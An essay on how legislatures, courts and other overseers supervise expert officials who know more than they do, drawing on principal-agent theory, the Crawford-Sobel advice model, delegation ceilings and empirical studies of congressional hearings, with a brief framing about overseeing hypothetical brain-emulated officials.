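# How institutions supervise experts who know more than their overseers, and the lessons for emulated officials

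## What is the problem when overseers know less than the people they oversee?

In many democracies the head of the central bank must testify before legislators who know much less about monetary policy. Suppose a member of the finance committee asks why the bank did not raise interest rates six months earlier, when prices were already climbing. The central banker replies that the bank's models showed inflation would fade on its own, and that an earlier increase would have needlessly put people out of work. The legislator cannot rerun the models, has not seen the forecasts that the bank's staff discarded, and has perhaps five minutes before the next member's turn. The answer may be right or may be a plausible excuse for a mistake, and the legislator has no way to tell which during the hearing.

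Bank regulators are in much the same position, as are judges who hear expert witnesses and parliamentary committees that supervise intelligence services. Economists and political scientists study this as a problem of delegation between a "principal", who wants something done, and an "agent", who does it. Delegation usually involves a gap in knowledge. As the political scientist McCubbins points out in *Abdication or Delegation?*, people entrust their health to doctors and their children to schools because doctors and teachers are better at the work. A legislature that understood monetary policy as well as the central bank would have less reason to delegate it.

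### Basic terms

An overseer is a person or body with formal authority to direct, correct or remove an official or organisation. A homeowner who hires a builder to redo a bathroom is an overseer on a small scale, because they can change the plans or dismiss the builder. An expertise asymmetry is a lasting gap in which the people being overseen understand the work or its facts better than the overseer does. The builder knows better than the homeowner which walls carry weight, and that will still be true when the job ends.

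*The Economics of Agency* (Arrow, 1984) distinguishes hidden action from hidden information, two problems that call for different remedies. Hidden action is conduct that the overseer cannot observe, such as whether a building crew put one coat of sealant behind the tiles or two. Similarly, a patient cannot check whether a doctor was as diligent as possible. Hidden information means facts that the overseen know and the overseer does not, as when a builder lifts an old floor, finds rot in a joist and doesn't mention it. In such cases the overseer may watch everything the agent does and still not know whether it was right, because the right choice depended on something only the agent had seen. Life insurers have this problem with applicants, some of whom know better than the company how likely they are to die young.

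Overseers cannot reliably judge the work by its results either. Arrow notes that if the outcome depended only on the agent's conduct, the principal could infer the conduct from the outcome. Usually luck also affects the outcome, so a bathroom wall may leak even after careful work, or stay dry despite careless work. Even an overseer who sees poor work may be unable to prove it. CORE Econ's *Unit 10 Market successes and failures*, a textbook chapter, makes this point about employers, who cannot write a required level of effort into a contract if a court cannot measure it.

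Discretion is the range of decisions an official may make without approval. The homeowner gives the builder discretion by telling him to pick any taps below a certain price. Agency loss is the difference between what the overseer would have chosen with full knowledge and what the official did. If the homeowner would have paid to replace the rotten joist, but the builder left it under the new floor, that is an agency loss.

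McCubbins distinguishes agency loss, the gap between what the overseer would have wanted and what the overseer gets, from agency costs, which are the agent's pay plus the time and money spent managing the agent. On this account, losses arise when three conditions hold together: the agent can act without prior consent, the agent's interests conflict with the overseer's, and the overseer has no effective check afterwards. Ignorance alone therefore need not cause much loss. A homeowner who knows nothing about plumbing does well enough with a builder who wants the same bathroom. These conditions omit honest mistakes, which also cause losses and which an overseer without expertise is badly placed to spot.

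### Four gaps, and a lack of will

To say that the legislator "knows less" than the central banker runs together several conditions with different cures.

One problem is that the overseer lacks facts. The legislator has not seen the discarded forecasts, and the bank could fix that immediately by publishing them. Such a gap can still last for years if somebody has the right to withhold the facts. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost 2026) gives the example of COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges keep using it in sentencing, with compulsory warnings about its limits. COMPAS is a fairly simple statistical model, and an expert could have explained it to the court if the developer had not claimed its workings as a trade secret.

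A legislator without training in economics may be no wiser after reading a central bank's forecasts. Another thousand pages will not help, but a staff economist might. Rost credits such staff with much of the legislature's ability to judge whether a central bank is meeting its inflation target and whether its testimony is sound. An overseer who lacks training can rely on someone who has it, but must then decide whether to trust this second expert.

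Overseers can also lack the time to check experts' work, even when they could understand it. A legislator who used to be an economist might need a week to work through the bank's reasoning and have only an afternoon. A sufficiently diligent reader can follow a 200-page judicial opinion, another of Rost's examples, but overseers have many such documents to read. *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability* (Lupia and McCubbins 1994) adds that close monitoring defeats one of the main reasons for delegating, which is to divide up the labour.

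The last gap is reasoning that the overseer could not follow even with help. Rost distinguishes opacity, where people lack access to the reasoning or the tools to interpret it, from incomprehensibility, where people have full access but no human mind could follow the steps. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a paper on AI governance, similarly distinguishes secrecy, which disclosure can in principle remove, from the overseer's limited capacity, which disclosure alone does not fix.

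Probably no human official has ever put overseers in this last position, since another specialist can normally retrace the argument. To a lay legislator, though, the difference may be hard to notice. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* cites the philosopher John Hardwig, who held that modern knowledge depends throughout on trusting experts whose reasoning the rest of us cannot verify. But the legislator can at least look for help in choosing whom to trust. Alvin Goldman, another philosopher the paper cites, proposed asking how an expert fares in argument against rivals, whether other experts agree, how accurate the expert has been before, and whether the expert has a conflict of interest. The first two tests need other experts who can follow the reasoning. If there are none, the overseer can only consider the expert's track record and conflicts of interest.

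An overseer who cannot follow an expert's reasoning may still be able to judge the work. Patients, for example, often know whether they have recovered without understanding the treatment. Rost calls the knowledge gap bounded if overseers can still assess performance independently and radical if they cannot, and treats the shift from one to the other as gradual.

None of this helps when an overseer could find out but doesn't want to. McCubbins reports an explanation by Louis Fisher, a scholar of Congress, that the benefits of oversight are collective goods, so an individual member who spends time on it gains little. An overseer may even benefit from neglecting oversight. McCubbins describes the "iron triangle", in which an agency gets funds from a congressional committee, an industry gets influence over the agency, and the committee's members get money and votes from the industry. Better reports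 and cleverer staff would not change this, because the members may already understand the agency perfectly well and still benefit from leaving it alone.

Lack of will is easy to mistake for lack of knowledge. A committee that never asked and one that asked but could not understand the answer may both correct nothing, and after a scandal the members of either have an incentive to claim that officials kept them in the dark. Checking whether the overseers used the documents, staff and power to summon witnesses they already had can help distinguish the two. Lack of time is the hardest case to classify, because busy legislators have usually chosen what to be busy with. Hiring experts is a sensible reform if a committee failed because it lacked expertise, but if its members did not want to look, they will not read the experts' reports.

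### Weber's argument and a reply

The German sociologist Max Weber set out the classic pessimistic view early in the twentieth century. He wrote that bureaucratic administration means "domination through knowledge" (quoted in *Official Secrets*, Healy 2006), and he thought technical knowledge was enough by itself to give officials extraordinary power. In his view, a politician facing a trained official was a dilettante facing an expert, and it hardly mattered whether officials answered to a king, a parliament or an entire electorate with the right to remove them.

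Officials add to their advantage in training by keeping secrets. In the passage that Harper's translates in *Weber* (2009), they hide their knowledge and intentions as far as they can to escape criticism. Weber accepted that some fields, such as diplomacy and military affairs, need secrecy, but he thought the habit spread far beyond them, and he called the "official secret" the specific invention of bureaucracy. Officials will therefore resist when a parliament tries to inform itself through its own experts, interest groups or formal inquiries, because an ill-informed parliament is weak.

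Weber's evidence was a set of historical examples. Prussian officials ignored Frederick the Great's decrees abolishing serfdom, dismissing them as an amateur's passing notions. The Persian shah's treasury officials even used a secret script. These examples show that officials can resist rulers who know less than they do, but not how often it happens. Weber also described limits on officials' advantage. He thought a constitutional king could control officials better than an absolute monarch could, because criticism of the officials was at least partly public and the king did not depend on them for all his information. Rulers also used experts to check one another. In business matters, private firms generally knew more than the officials did.

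Lupia and McCubbins answer Weber by pointing to much the same sources of knowledge: outside information, rival experts and interested parties who know the facts. They complain that both sides had assumed what they needed to prove. Pessimists assumed that legislators cannot learn what officials know, while optimists pointed to the legislature's control of budgets and appointments and assumed that legislators would know when to use it. Most legislatures never give up the power to reward and punish. Lupia and McCubbins argue that delegation becomes abdication when legislators cannot tell helpful actions from harmful ones and so do not know how to respond.

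The dispute then comes down to whether legislators can learn enough. They can look for themselves, which is slow and expensive. They can ask the officials, who have the information but may not want to share it. Or they can ask a third party that knows the field, such as an affected company or a campaign group, and risk being misled for that party's own ends. Lupia and McCubbins observe that anyone who reports to a legislator has the opportunity to lie, though not always a motive. Legislators can reduce the motive, for instance by punishing false reports or by hearing from adversaries who have reason to expose each other's lies. Lupia and McCubbins support this argument with a formal model and conclude that delegation to experts "need not be equivalent to abdication". *Representation or abdication?* (2000), by the same two political scientists, extends the argument to citizens and the institutions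 they rely on.

In his later essay, McCubbins says that legislators need enough information to infer, with some accuracy, whether an agency is serving their interests, but they need not master the technical details. The finance committee member does not have to rebuild the central bank's model if a hostile economist has already examined it and found nothing wrong.

This is a good reply to Weber, within limits. It shows that control is possible, but by the 1994 paper's standard legislators need only sometimes reach the decision they would have reached with full knowledge. How often they do so has to be learned from actual legislatures. The reply also assumes that a legislator who spends enough on direct monitoring will find out what a proposal would do. That is reasonable when legislators lack facts, training or time, all of which money can buy. It does not hold for reasoning that no human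 could follow however much was spent, and the reply can do little about legislators who would rather not learn.

### Emulated officials

A brain emulation is a computer model of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to think and act as that person would. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) contrasts it with a simulation, which matches a system's outputs without necessarily reproducing their inner causes. Its example is a language model trained on somebody's diary. Asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, the model would most likely invent something plausible, whereas an emulation would recall the memory or report that it had none. An emulated official would be a brain emulation that holds public office or exercises public power, such as a copy of an experienced bank supervisor that decides which banks may take deposits. None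 exists. Researchers have run simulations approaching the scale of a human brain only as feasibility studies, with much simplified biology. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (November 2026) described a five-year plan to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists have yet to collect, and noted doubts about its feasibility.

Some writers on AI safety have nonetheless considered giving power to such minds rather than to less familiar kinds of AI. *Whole brain emulation*, a profile by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gives two reasons for doing so. An emulation might inherit the motives of the person copied, whereas the goals of other advanced AI systems are uncertain. People also have long experience of understanding human minds, so they might notice sooner if something went wrong. The profile gives reasons for doubt as well.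 Human motives might not survive in such a strange setting, and humans can already be untrustworthy, selfish and cruel. Emulations could run faster than people and exist in many copies, and because they would not age, a bad government run by them might last a very long time. Emulations would therefore need oversight even if the people copied were trustworthy.

There are no emulated officials to observe, so the natural evidence is the record of human ones. An emulation that met the definition would act for the same reasons as the original, so it would probably inherit whatever leads human officials to hide mistakes or guard their territory. At least at first, the overseers would be the same legislators, judges and inspectors as now, with the same limited time. Human institutions have also tried many remedies for their own ignorance, and some of the failures are well documented.

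The analogy between human experts and emulated officials is weakest when overseers understand far less than the officials they oversee. Rost argues that a central bank's overseers have several checks that can fail separately, so a bank that explains itself badly must still answer to a committee, and its leaders must still go through the appointments process. If the overseers could not evaluate the bank's performance at all, these checks would fail together, because each depends on that ability. Human institutions therefore provide much better evidence about oversight when overseers lack facts, training, time or will than when no human can follow the reasoning of those they oversee.

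## What does theory say an uninformed overseer can achieve?

Lupia and McCubbins' reply to Weber depends on how much an overseer can learn from an expert with aims of her own. Economists usually study this with a model of advice from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). Suppose a town council must decide how high to build a sea wall. The right height depends on storms and the sea bed, which the council's engineer has studied. The council knows only that the right height is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10 metres. Whatever the right height is, the engineer wants the wall half a metre higher, perhaps because people will blame her for a flood and she pays none of the cost. Both sides know this. She can tell the council anything, and the council then builds what it thinks best.

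In the usual notation, the true state x is uniform on 0 to 1, so here 1 stands for 10 metres. The overseer wants a decision equal to x, and the expert wants x + b, where b is her bias, here 0.05. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the decision and that side's ideal, so missing by two metres is four times as bad as missing by one. Ottaviani (2000) solves this version in *The Economics of Advice*, a paper about financial advisers who earn commission.

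### What the expert can credibly say

The engineer cannot credibly report an exact height. If the council believed her figures, she would add half a metre to each. If it learned to subtract half a metre, she would add a whole one.

She can still say something vaguer. Suppose she says only "low", "medium" or "high", each covering a range of heights, and the council builds to the middle of whichever range she names. At the border between two ranges, she must be indifferent between the two words. Otherwise she would use one word for heights in the other's range, and the council would stop interpreting that word as before. Since she wants a wall half a metre above the border, she is indifferent only if the middle of the upper range is further from the border than the middle of the lower one. Each range must therefore be 4b longer than the one below it, which here is two metres.

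This limits how many ranges fit. If the shortest has length s, then N ranges have a total length of Ns + 2N(N−1)b, which must equal 1. Because s must be positive, N messages are possible only if 2N(N−1)b < 1. With b = 0.05, the left-hand side is 0.6 for three messages and 1.2 for four, so at most three messages are possible.

The cut-offs fall at about 0.133 and 0.467, or 1.33 and 4.67 metres, and the council builds 0.67, 3 or 7.33 metres. At the lower cut-off the engineer would like 1.83 metres, which is equally far from 0.67 and 3. The council's expected loss is about 0.0159, a typical error of 1.3 metres. With no advice it would build 5 metres and expect a loss of 0.0833, a typical error of 2.9 metres. Advice in three vague words therefore removes about four-fifths of the loss. Most of the remaining loss comes from the top range, where "high" covers more than five metres.

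Three messages is the best case. As *Optimally Biased Expertise* (2022) points out, any informative equilibrium in such a model coexists with less informative ones, including one in which the advice is worthless. If the council ignores the engineer, she has no reason to study the sea bed, and if she has not studied it, the council is right to ignore her. The theorem still holds, although Kono and Kandori (2021) found mistakes in the original proof and gave a new one in their *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel*.

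People in laboratory experiments behave roughly as the theory predicts. *The Informational Theory of Legislative Committees* reports an experiment in which biased committee members advised a legislature. Their advice improved its decisions despite their biases, but members passed on less information when their biases were more extreme.

Theorists have also looked for ways to get more out of the expert. Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007), in *Noisy talk*, show that a small chance of garbled messages makes advice more useful for almost every size of bias. They credit the idea to Roger Myerson, whose example involves a carrier pigeon that arrives only half the time. The sender releases it in only one of two situations, so a recipient who sees no pigeon cannot tell whether it got lost or was never sent. That doubt makes communication possible where a reliable pigeon would have been useless. In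 a more practical result from the same literature, the overseer does better still by promising to accept the decision of an arbitrator who hears the expert. The promise matters because it stops the overseer from exploiting what the expert reveals.

### Letting the expert decide

The simplest promise of this kind is to let the expert decide. The engineer will then build half a metre too high every time, a loss to the council of b², or 0.0025. That is less than a sixth of its loss when it keeps the decision and gets the best possible advice, because building half a metre too high does less harm than deciding without some of what the engineer knows.

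Ottaviani shows that in this version of the model, delegation beats advice whenever the advice carries any information. Wouter Dessein's *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002) concludes more generally that an overseer should prefer delegating to asking for advice as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to the overseer's uncertainty. Dessein also finds that keeping a veto usually leaves the overseer worse off, unless the conflict is extreme.

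That is an awkward result for legislatures, which like to keep vetoes, because delegation works here only if the council has committed not to change the engineer's choice. Once she has chosen 5.5 metres, the council can work out that 5 would suit it better. If it is free to cut the wall to 5, she will expect the cut and pad her figure, and the council will again learn no more from her than three vague words can convey.

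Neither advice nor delegation helps when the bias is large enough. Once b reaches 0.25, the expert cannot credibly send even two different messages, so the overseer learns nothing from her advice. Full delegation still beats guessing until b reaches 1/(2√3), about 0.289. If the engineer wanted the wall three metres too high, the council would do better to build it 5 metres high without consulting her than to let her decide.

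The council can also let the engineer choose any height up to a ceiling. Bengt Holmström, who began the study of this problem in the 1970s, showed that the best ceiling in this example is 1 − b, or 9.5 metres. She chooses the ceiling whenever the right height is above 9 metres. The right heights in that range average 9.5 metres, which is what the council would build if it knew only that the right height was above 9. The loss falls slightly, to b² − 4b³/3, or 0.0023. The ceiling reduces the loss much more when the bias is larger. The table applies Ottaviani's formulas to four sizes of bias. For all four, the loss from deciding without advice is 0.0833.

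| Bias (b) | Believable messages | Loss with advice | Loss if the expert decides | Loss if she decides under a ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.0159 | 0.0025 | 0.0023 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.0608 | 0.0400 | 0.0293 |
| 0.27 | 1 (no information) | 0.0833 | 0.0729 | 0.0467 |
| 0.40 | 1 (no information) | 0.0833 | 0.1600 | 0.0747 |

At b = 0.4 the engineer wants four metres too many. Full delegation is almost twice as bad as guessing, but employing her with a ceiling of 6 metres is still better than guessing. The benefit disappears only at b = 0.5, where the ceiling is 5 metres and she always builds to it.

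Some overseers can rule out options in advance but cannot promise to accept the expert's choice among the rest. Kolotilin, Li and Li (2013), in *Optimal Limited Authority for Principal*, give the example of a university that decides on tenure after a department's recommendation. The university could raise the lecturer's pay or put off the decision, but it has committed itself to "up or out", meaning it must either grant tenure or dismiss the lecturer. Because the university has fewer options, the department has less to gain from exaggerating. An overseer who rules out options in this way always does better than one who only listens, and can do better than one who delegates everything when the expert's bias is larger.

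Anesi and Seidmann (2009), in *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States*, describe a similar restriction in the courts. Jurors who are unsure about murder may be tempted to compromise on manslaughter, so judges instruct them to convict on a charge only if they agree the defendant committed that offence. Without the middle option, a doubtful jury is more likely to acquit.

Delegation's advantage over advice also depends on how many options there are. A wall can be any height, but many official decisions, such as whether to license a drug, are yes or no. *Accept or Reject* models a yes-or-no decision and finds that informative advice and delegation lead to the same outcome when the overseer has no information of her own. Giving up control was not clearly better in the laboratory legislature either. In theory, a "closed rule", which limits the legislature's power to amend a committee's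 proposal, brings out more information than an open rule. In the experiment, however, when biases were moderate, this mattered less than the open rule's advantage in keeping outcomes from favouring the committee.

### Allies and their limits

In the sea-wall example, as b shrinks, the council gets finer advice and loses less by delegating, and the ceiling rises. The general rule, which political scientists call the ally principle, is that an overseer should, other things equal, delegate more to those who share its aims. *Delegating to Enemies* (Gersen and Vermeule 2012) describes this as an axiom of institutional design that theories of delegation in public law universally assume. A companion rule, the uncertainty principle, holds that delegation is worth more when the overseer is less sure of the facts.

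Both rules have exceptions. Gersen and Vermeule argue that the ally principle has failed in many historical cases. One reason is that an official with different aims may get better evidence from other people. Tai (2013), in *A Reverse Rationale for Reliance on Regulators*, considers US drug approval. Even if Congress could read clinical trials perfectly well, a manufacturer that had to persuade only Congress might collect just enough evidence to win approval. The Food and Drug Administration may demand more, which forces the manufacturer to run better trials. On this account, Congress benefits from an agency that is harder to persuade than it is.

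Whether the uncertainty principle holds depends on how likely each possible state is. Anesi and Seidmann construct a case with three possible states, not all equally likely, in which greater risk makes delegation less valuable. They also find that when there are few possible states, a small change in an expert's bias usually doesn't change how many options she should have. Following the ally principle closely would mean adjusting an official's powers after every slight shift in the official's views, which would be a mistake in such cases.

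### Why officials become experts

So far the engineer has already known the right height. In practice somebody has to spend years learning about sea beds, and Gailmard and Patty (2007), in *Slackers and Zealots*, ask why an official would bother. Much of what a good official knows, such as an agency's records system or the fine points of its rules, is worth little in any other job, and civil-service pay scales leave little room to reward people for learning it. Gailmard and Patty conclude that legislatures give officials discretion in order to motivate them to become experts.

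Their model has a legislature and an official interacting over two periods. In each period the legislature sets a window of permitted policies around its best guess, as in Epstein and O'Halloran's work on delegation. An informed official chooses the policy that produces exactly the outcome she wants if the window includes it, and otherwise chooses the closest permitted policy. The legislature cannot tell whether an official is a "zealot", who cares about policy, or a "slacker", who cares only about pay. Each official decides whether to spend c on becoming an expert, and later whether to stay at the government wage r or leave for a higher outside wage w.

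Slackers never learn the job, since they gain nothing from better policy and will leave anyway. A zealot who has learned it compares making the decision herself with a wide window to leaving it to an uninformed newcomer with the original window. She stays if her gain from deciding exceeds w − r + zc, where z is the share of zealots among recruits. The zc term reflects the chance that her replacement is also a zealot, who would learn the job too, so zealots are less inclined to stay when more recruits are zealots. Job security also matters, because in this model expertise is worth acquiring over two periods but not over one.

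Only two kinds of bureaucracy are then possible. In one, called a regime of clerkship, nobody learns much and officials soon leave. In the other, called "politicized competence", the experts stay for their whole careers and bend policy towards their own views. The civil-service ideal of the neutral expert, who is fully informed and has no policy preferences, appears only if officials and the legislature already agree. On this view, the legislature partly creates the expertise asymmetry itself, and if it narrows the window to protect itself from experts, it may end up with officials who know little more than it does.

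The argument explains a pattern but doesn't measure it. It assumes that the legislature cannot reward or punish officials for results, which some governments try to do. It also leaves out professional pride, which might lead an official with no policy agenda to master the job. Gailmard and Patty also conclude, according to Magazinnik's MIT lectures, *Introduction to the American Political Process*, that an overseer will accept this bargain only if the official's preferences are not too far from the overseer's own.

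In other models, more discretion can lead to less expertise, depending on the details of what an official may do, though the opposite is a reasonable first guess. Stephenson (2007) reviews several of these models in *Bureaucratic Decision Costs and Endogenous Agency Expertise*. Bendor and Meirowitz found that a legislature may prefer an official whose views are relatively far from its own, because only such an official would take the trouble to learn the facts. This is another exception to the ally principle. Szalay found that taking away moderate options can make an official study harder, because a mistake then has worse consequences. In Stephenson's own model, burdensome procedures can raise or lower an agency's expertise, depending on what the agency would have done if uninformed.

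### When inspections are unreliable

An overseer can inspect the work instead of relying on the expert's word. Most earlier models of inspection assumed that legislators who inspect learn the truth. *Information accuracy in legislative oversight* (Shikano, Stoffel and Tepe 2017) models inspections that are sometimes wrong. In this model, more accurate inspections usually lead officials to do better work, and legislators need fewer of them. But if accuracy is below a certain level, officials never do high-quality work.

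A simplified example shows how such a threshold can arise. Suppose an overseer inspects every job, and the reports are right 70% of the time. A careful official then gets a bad report 30% of the time and a careless one 70%. If a bad report costs an official 50 euros, being careful saves her 40% of that on average, or 20 euros. Suppose the extra effort is also worth 20 euros to her, so that she just breaks even. If reports are any less accurate, she does better to be careless. More frequent inspections cannot change this, because every job is already inspected, but a heavier penalty might.

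Shikano and colleagues then had people play legislators and officials in a laboratory. The accuracy of inspections was an important influence on what both sides did. This supports the idea that officials respond to how good the overseer's information is, but it doesn't establish that a sharp threshold exists. A laboratory game also cannot show where any threshold lies in a real agency, which would matter a good deal because an overseer without expertise is likely to inspect inaccurately.

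### What the models assume

The council in the sea-wall example knows that the engineer wants an extra half metre. Ottaviani observes that an overseer can't set the right ceiling without understanding the expert's aims. If the council believed the bias was half a metre when it was four metres, it would set the ceiling at 9.5 metres and expect a loss of about 0.0023. Its true expected loss would be about 0.109, worse than if it had ignored the engineer. Real overseers seldom have a reliable figure for an official's bias, and the official may have reason to hide it.

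The council also knows that the right height lies between 0 and 10 metres and how likely each height is. This is plausible for sea walls, where there are tide records, but much less so for a new financial product or a new kind of weapon. Under Dessein's rule, an overseer weighs the conflict of interest against its own uncertainty, but an overseer who does not know what could happen cannot easily judge how uncertain it is. The engineer knows more than the council but is no cleverer, and each can work out what the other will do.

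Finally, the council can enforce the limits it sets. It can see whether a wall is higher than 9.5 metres, and it can keep its promise not to interfere below that. *Communicating About Endogenous Issues* (2026) extends the theory of advice to decisions with many dimensions, and finds that there too it makes a large difference whether an overseer can commit in advance to a set of permitted actions and let the expert choose freely among them. In practice a later council may break its predecessor's promise after an election, and an engineer who expects this will start inflating her figures again. Ceilings also don't prevent misconduct the council cannot see. The standard model of advice covers hidden information but not hidden action, so it doesn't help a council whose wall is the right height but has poor foundations.

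## How well have legislatures overseen expert agencies?

*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) named two kinds of oversight, and political scientists still use its terms. In police-patrol oversight, the overseer routinely inspects a sample of an agency's work. For example, a town council that cannot see the foundations of its sea wall could send someone to dig at a few points along it every month. In fire-alarm oversight, the overseer waits for affected parties or insiders to complain, then investigates. The same council could wait until a resident reports a crack.

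The Legislative Reorganization Act of 1946, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual*, requires committees of the US Congress to exercise "continuous watchfulness" over the agencies in their field and to study the reports those agencies submit. For decades afterwards, scholars complained that committees did little of this. McCubbins and Schwartz replied that Congress did oversee agencies, but had chosen a method that required less work. In *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability*, Cameron and Gordon (2021) explain the argument that administrative procedures let private interests tell Congress when an agency departs from its wishes. For instance, if an agency must publish a draft rule and invite comments, the companies and unions concerned will read it closely, so Congress doesn't have to.

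Legislators have good reasons to prefer responding to complaints ("alarms") over routinely inspecting an agency's work ("patrols"). Complaints direct them to decisions that someone strongly objects to, whereas most of the decisions they would review on patrol bother nobody. The person complaining also spends most of the time and money needed to find the problem. Legislators who then step in earn the gratitude of a voter or donor, which they wouldn't get by reading an agency's accounts. Officials who expect complaints may also behave better in the first place. Finally, complaints can supply expertise that legislators lack, since an airline that complains about an aviation rule usually understands aviation.

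### Who rings the alarm?

But an alarm rings only where someone is both harmed and organised. Cameron and Gordon describe work by the economist Canice Prendergast on agencies that hand out benefits. Clients complain when an agency wrongly refuses them a pension but not when it wrongly grants one, just as students complain only about grades that are too low. Officials who want to avoid complaints therefore have a reason to approve claims. In a formal model by Hopenhayn and Lohmann (1996), lopsided information from outside similarly leads to biased and inconsistent regulation.

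Some harms produce no complaints because the victims do not know about them. A slightly lax limit on a pollutant may cause a few hundred extra cancers across a country, but no patient can tell that theirs was one of them. The manufacturer knows what a stricter limit would cost. Seifter (2018) lists obstacles to overseeing US state agencies that include the agencies' opacity and a lobbying community biased towards business. Secret intelligence work is an extreme case, since the people affected may never learn of it, and an insider usually has to raise the alarm.

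Too many alarms are also a problem. Cameron and Gordon cite a model of appeal courts in which a dissenting judge alerts the Supreme Court to a decision it might want to reverse. If the dissenter's views are too extreme, she objects even to trivial departures, and the Court stops responding to her dissents. Legislators who cannot judge the merits of a complaint have the same problem with a campaign group that objects to everything. Even a justified complaint achieves nothing until a legislator takes it up, so Hall and Miler (2008) argue that scholars should study individual members' decisions to intervene as well as the procedures that let people complain.

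### When Congress holds hearings

Most of the statistical evidence concerns committee hearings, because researchers can count them. In *Congressional Oversight Hearings and Policy Control*, McGrath counted the days that 40 standing committees of the House and Senate spent on oversight hearings between 1947 and 2006. Committees averaged about 22 days per year, with a range from 0 to 417. The count can exceed 365 because a committee can hold several hearings on the same day. McGrath tested whether committees held more hearings when they disagreed with the president and when they had more expertise. McGrath measured disagreement as the distance between the president and the committee's median member on an ideological scale based largely on voting records, and expertise as the average number of terms that members had served on the committee.

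Greater distance led to more hearings only when the president's opponents controlled the committee. For a House committee in that position, a rise in distance from 0.4 to 0.8 increased expected hearing days by 56%, from 25 to 39. McGrath's main estimate also implies that each additional term of average service added roughly 7% more hearing days under an opposing president than it did under a friendly one. It is unclear whether experience makes any difference under a friendly president, because the estimate changes from positive to negative once McGrath allows for lasting differences between committees.

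So committees appear to use what they know mainly when they have a motive to. This fits the ally principle, but it also suggests that committees may miss honest mistakes by agencies they agree with. McGrath's measures are rough, however. They use the president's views as a proxy for every agency's views and length of service as a proxy for expertise, but long-serving members may hold more hearings because they have more power.

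King, Wood and Gailmard, in *Bureaucratic Agency Problems and Legislative Oversight*, avoided one of these problems by using a survey of expert observers to give each agency its own ideological score. They paired every committee, except those that allocate money, with every agency in each year from 1983 to 2010, and counted the hearings that mentioned the agency and took testimony from its staff. Committees held more hearings on agencies that issued more rules and on agencies whose views were further from their own, but the effects were tiny. When different parties controlled the two chambers, 500 more rules from an agency went with about one more hearing by a given committee. A one-standard-deviation increase in ideological distance raised the number of hearings by only about 3% of a standard deviation.

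King and colleagues also found that a committee held more hearings when it disagreed with its counterpart in the other chamber. They describe this as a possible arms race, in which each committee tries to counter the other's influence on the agency. Having more overseers does not seem to give Congress more control. Using a survey of federal executives, Clinton, Lewis and Selin (2014) found that, in periods when the president came from the opposing party, Congress had less influence over an agency relative to the president when more committees oversaw it.

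Officials also give Congress less analytical information under divided government. Ban, Park and You (2022) measured this information in witnesses' testimony and found a significant drop among officials, both in oversight hearings and in hearings on new laws, but no such change among other kinds of witness. Crawford and Sobel's model of advice predicts this. Congress therefore learns less from each official under divided government, which is also when it holds more hearings.

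### What happens in the hearings

The number of hearings is a good measure of oversight only if oversight takes place in them. MacDonald, in *The Rise and Fall of Congressional Oversight of the Bureaucracy*, checked this for the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, which covers health, energy, telecommunications and much else. MacDonald collected more than 2,700 hearings from 1969 to 2018, excluding those on proposed laws, and recorded the affiliations of over 26,000 witnesses. For a random sample of 365 hearings from across the period, MacDonald also read the chair's opening statement to determine the hearing's purpose.

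| Main purpose of the hearing | Share of the sample |
|---|---|
| Scrutinising an agency's decisions | 46% |
| Exploring a problem, with some scrutiny of an agency | 7% |
| Exploring a problem, with no scrutiny of any agency | 45% |
| Promoting a programme | 2% |

At one hearing in the 1980s, for example, legislators asked why car insurance had become so expensive. No federal agency regulated it, so they had no agency to oversee.

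Reading 2,700 opening statements would have taken too long, so MacDonald used the number of executive-branch witnesses as a measure of oversight. Among the 1987 and 1988 hearings, all of which MacDonald had read, a hearing with three such witnesses had a 43% probability of being mainly about oversight, and a hearing with six had a 62% probability. By this measure, oversight peaked between the mid-1970s and the late 1980s and then fell. The share of hearings with no executive-branch witness rose from less than a fifth in the 1970s to almost 60% in 2017 and 2018. Counting hearing days would have hidden the decline, because the committee held more hearings after the mid-1990s but called fewer officials to them.

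The hearings that examined agencies also became less thorough. In 1981 and 1982 the committee spent five days on the Department of Energy's budget and heard from eight officials, including some from the bureaus that did the work. Between 1999 and 2018 it held fifteen hearings on that budget, and the Secretary of Energy was the only witness at thirteen of them. A cabinet secretary can defend a budget in general terms but is unlikely to know why a particular bureau chose one contractor over another.

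MacDonald studied one committee, and witnesses are only one way of learning about an agency. Selin and Moore examined other ways in *Keeping tabs on the executive*. In one of their examples, a House committee spent two years investigating a secret Facebook group in which US Border Patrol agents joked about the deaths of migrants. The committee read posts and emails, drew on reports by the department's inspector general, and published its findings without holding a hearing on the group. A study based on hearings would have missed this investigation.

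Selin and Moore collected the work done from 1999 to 2021 by the House and Senate committees with the widest oversight duties. The two committees held 3,061 hearings, published 744 oversight reports and received 6,248 documents from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency that works for Congress. Only 42% of the reports were connected to a hearing. The reports ranged from one page on the Department of Energy's plan to buy $13,000 treadmills for couriers of nuclear material to 3,592 pages on presidential pardons. Staff from both parties worked together on about 39% of them. Selin and Moore found little relationship between divided government and the number of hearings, reports or GAO documents.

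This makes Congress look busier and less partisan than the research on hearings does. Part of the difference is that Selin and Moore count inquiries into private industry as oversight, which would include the car insurance hearing. They also chose two committees whose main job is oversight. Still, their interviews suggest that hearings are a poor guide to what legislators know. One former staff member told them that "hearings aren't really about oversight, they're about politics", and committee staff described most hearings as a way to present what they had already found out.

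### Do agencies change?

All these studies measure oversight effort. It is harder to establish whether agencies behave differently afterwards, because researchers seldom have a measure of performance that works for many agencies and that all legislators accept. *Efficacy of Congressional Oversight* (Ban and Hill, 2025) uses improper payments, which are payments that an agency should not have made or made in the wrong amount. The government made $247 billion of them in 2022. Both parties want fewer, agencies estimate the rate by auditing samples of past payments, and Congress has held dozens of hearings on the subject.

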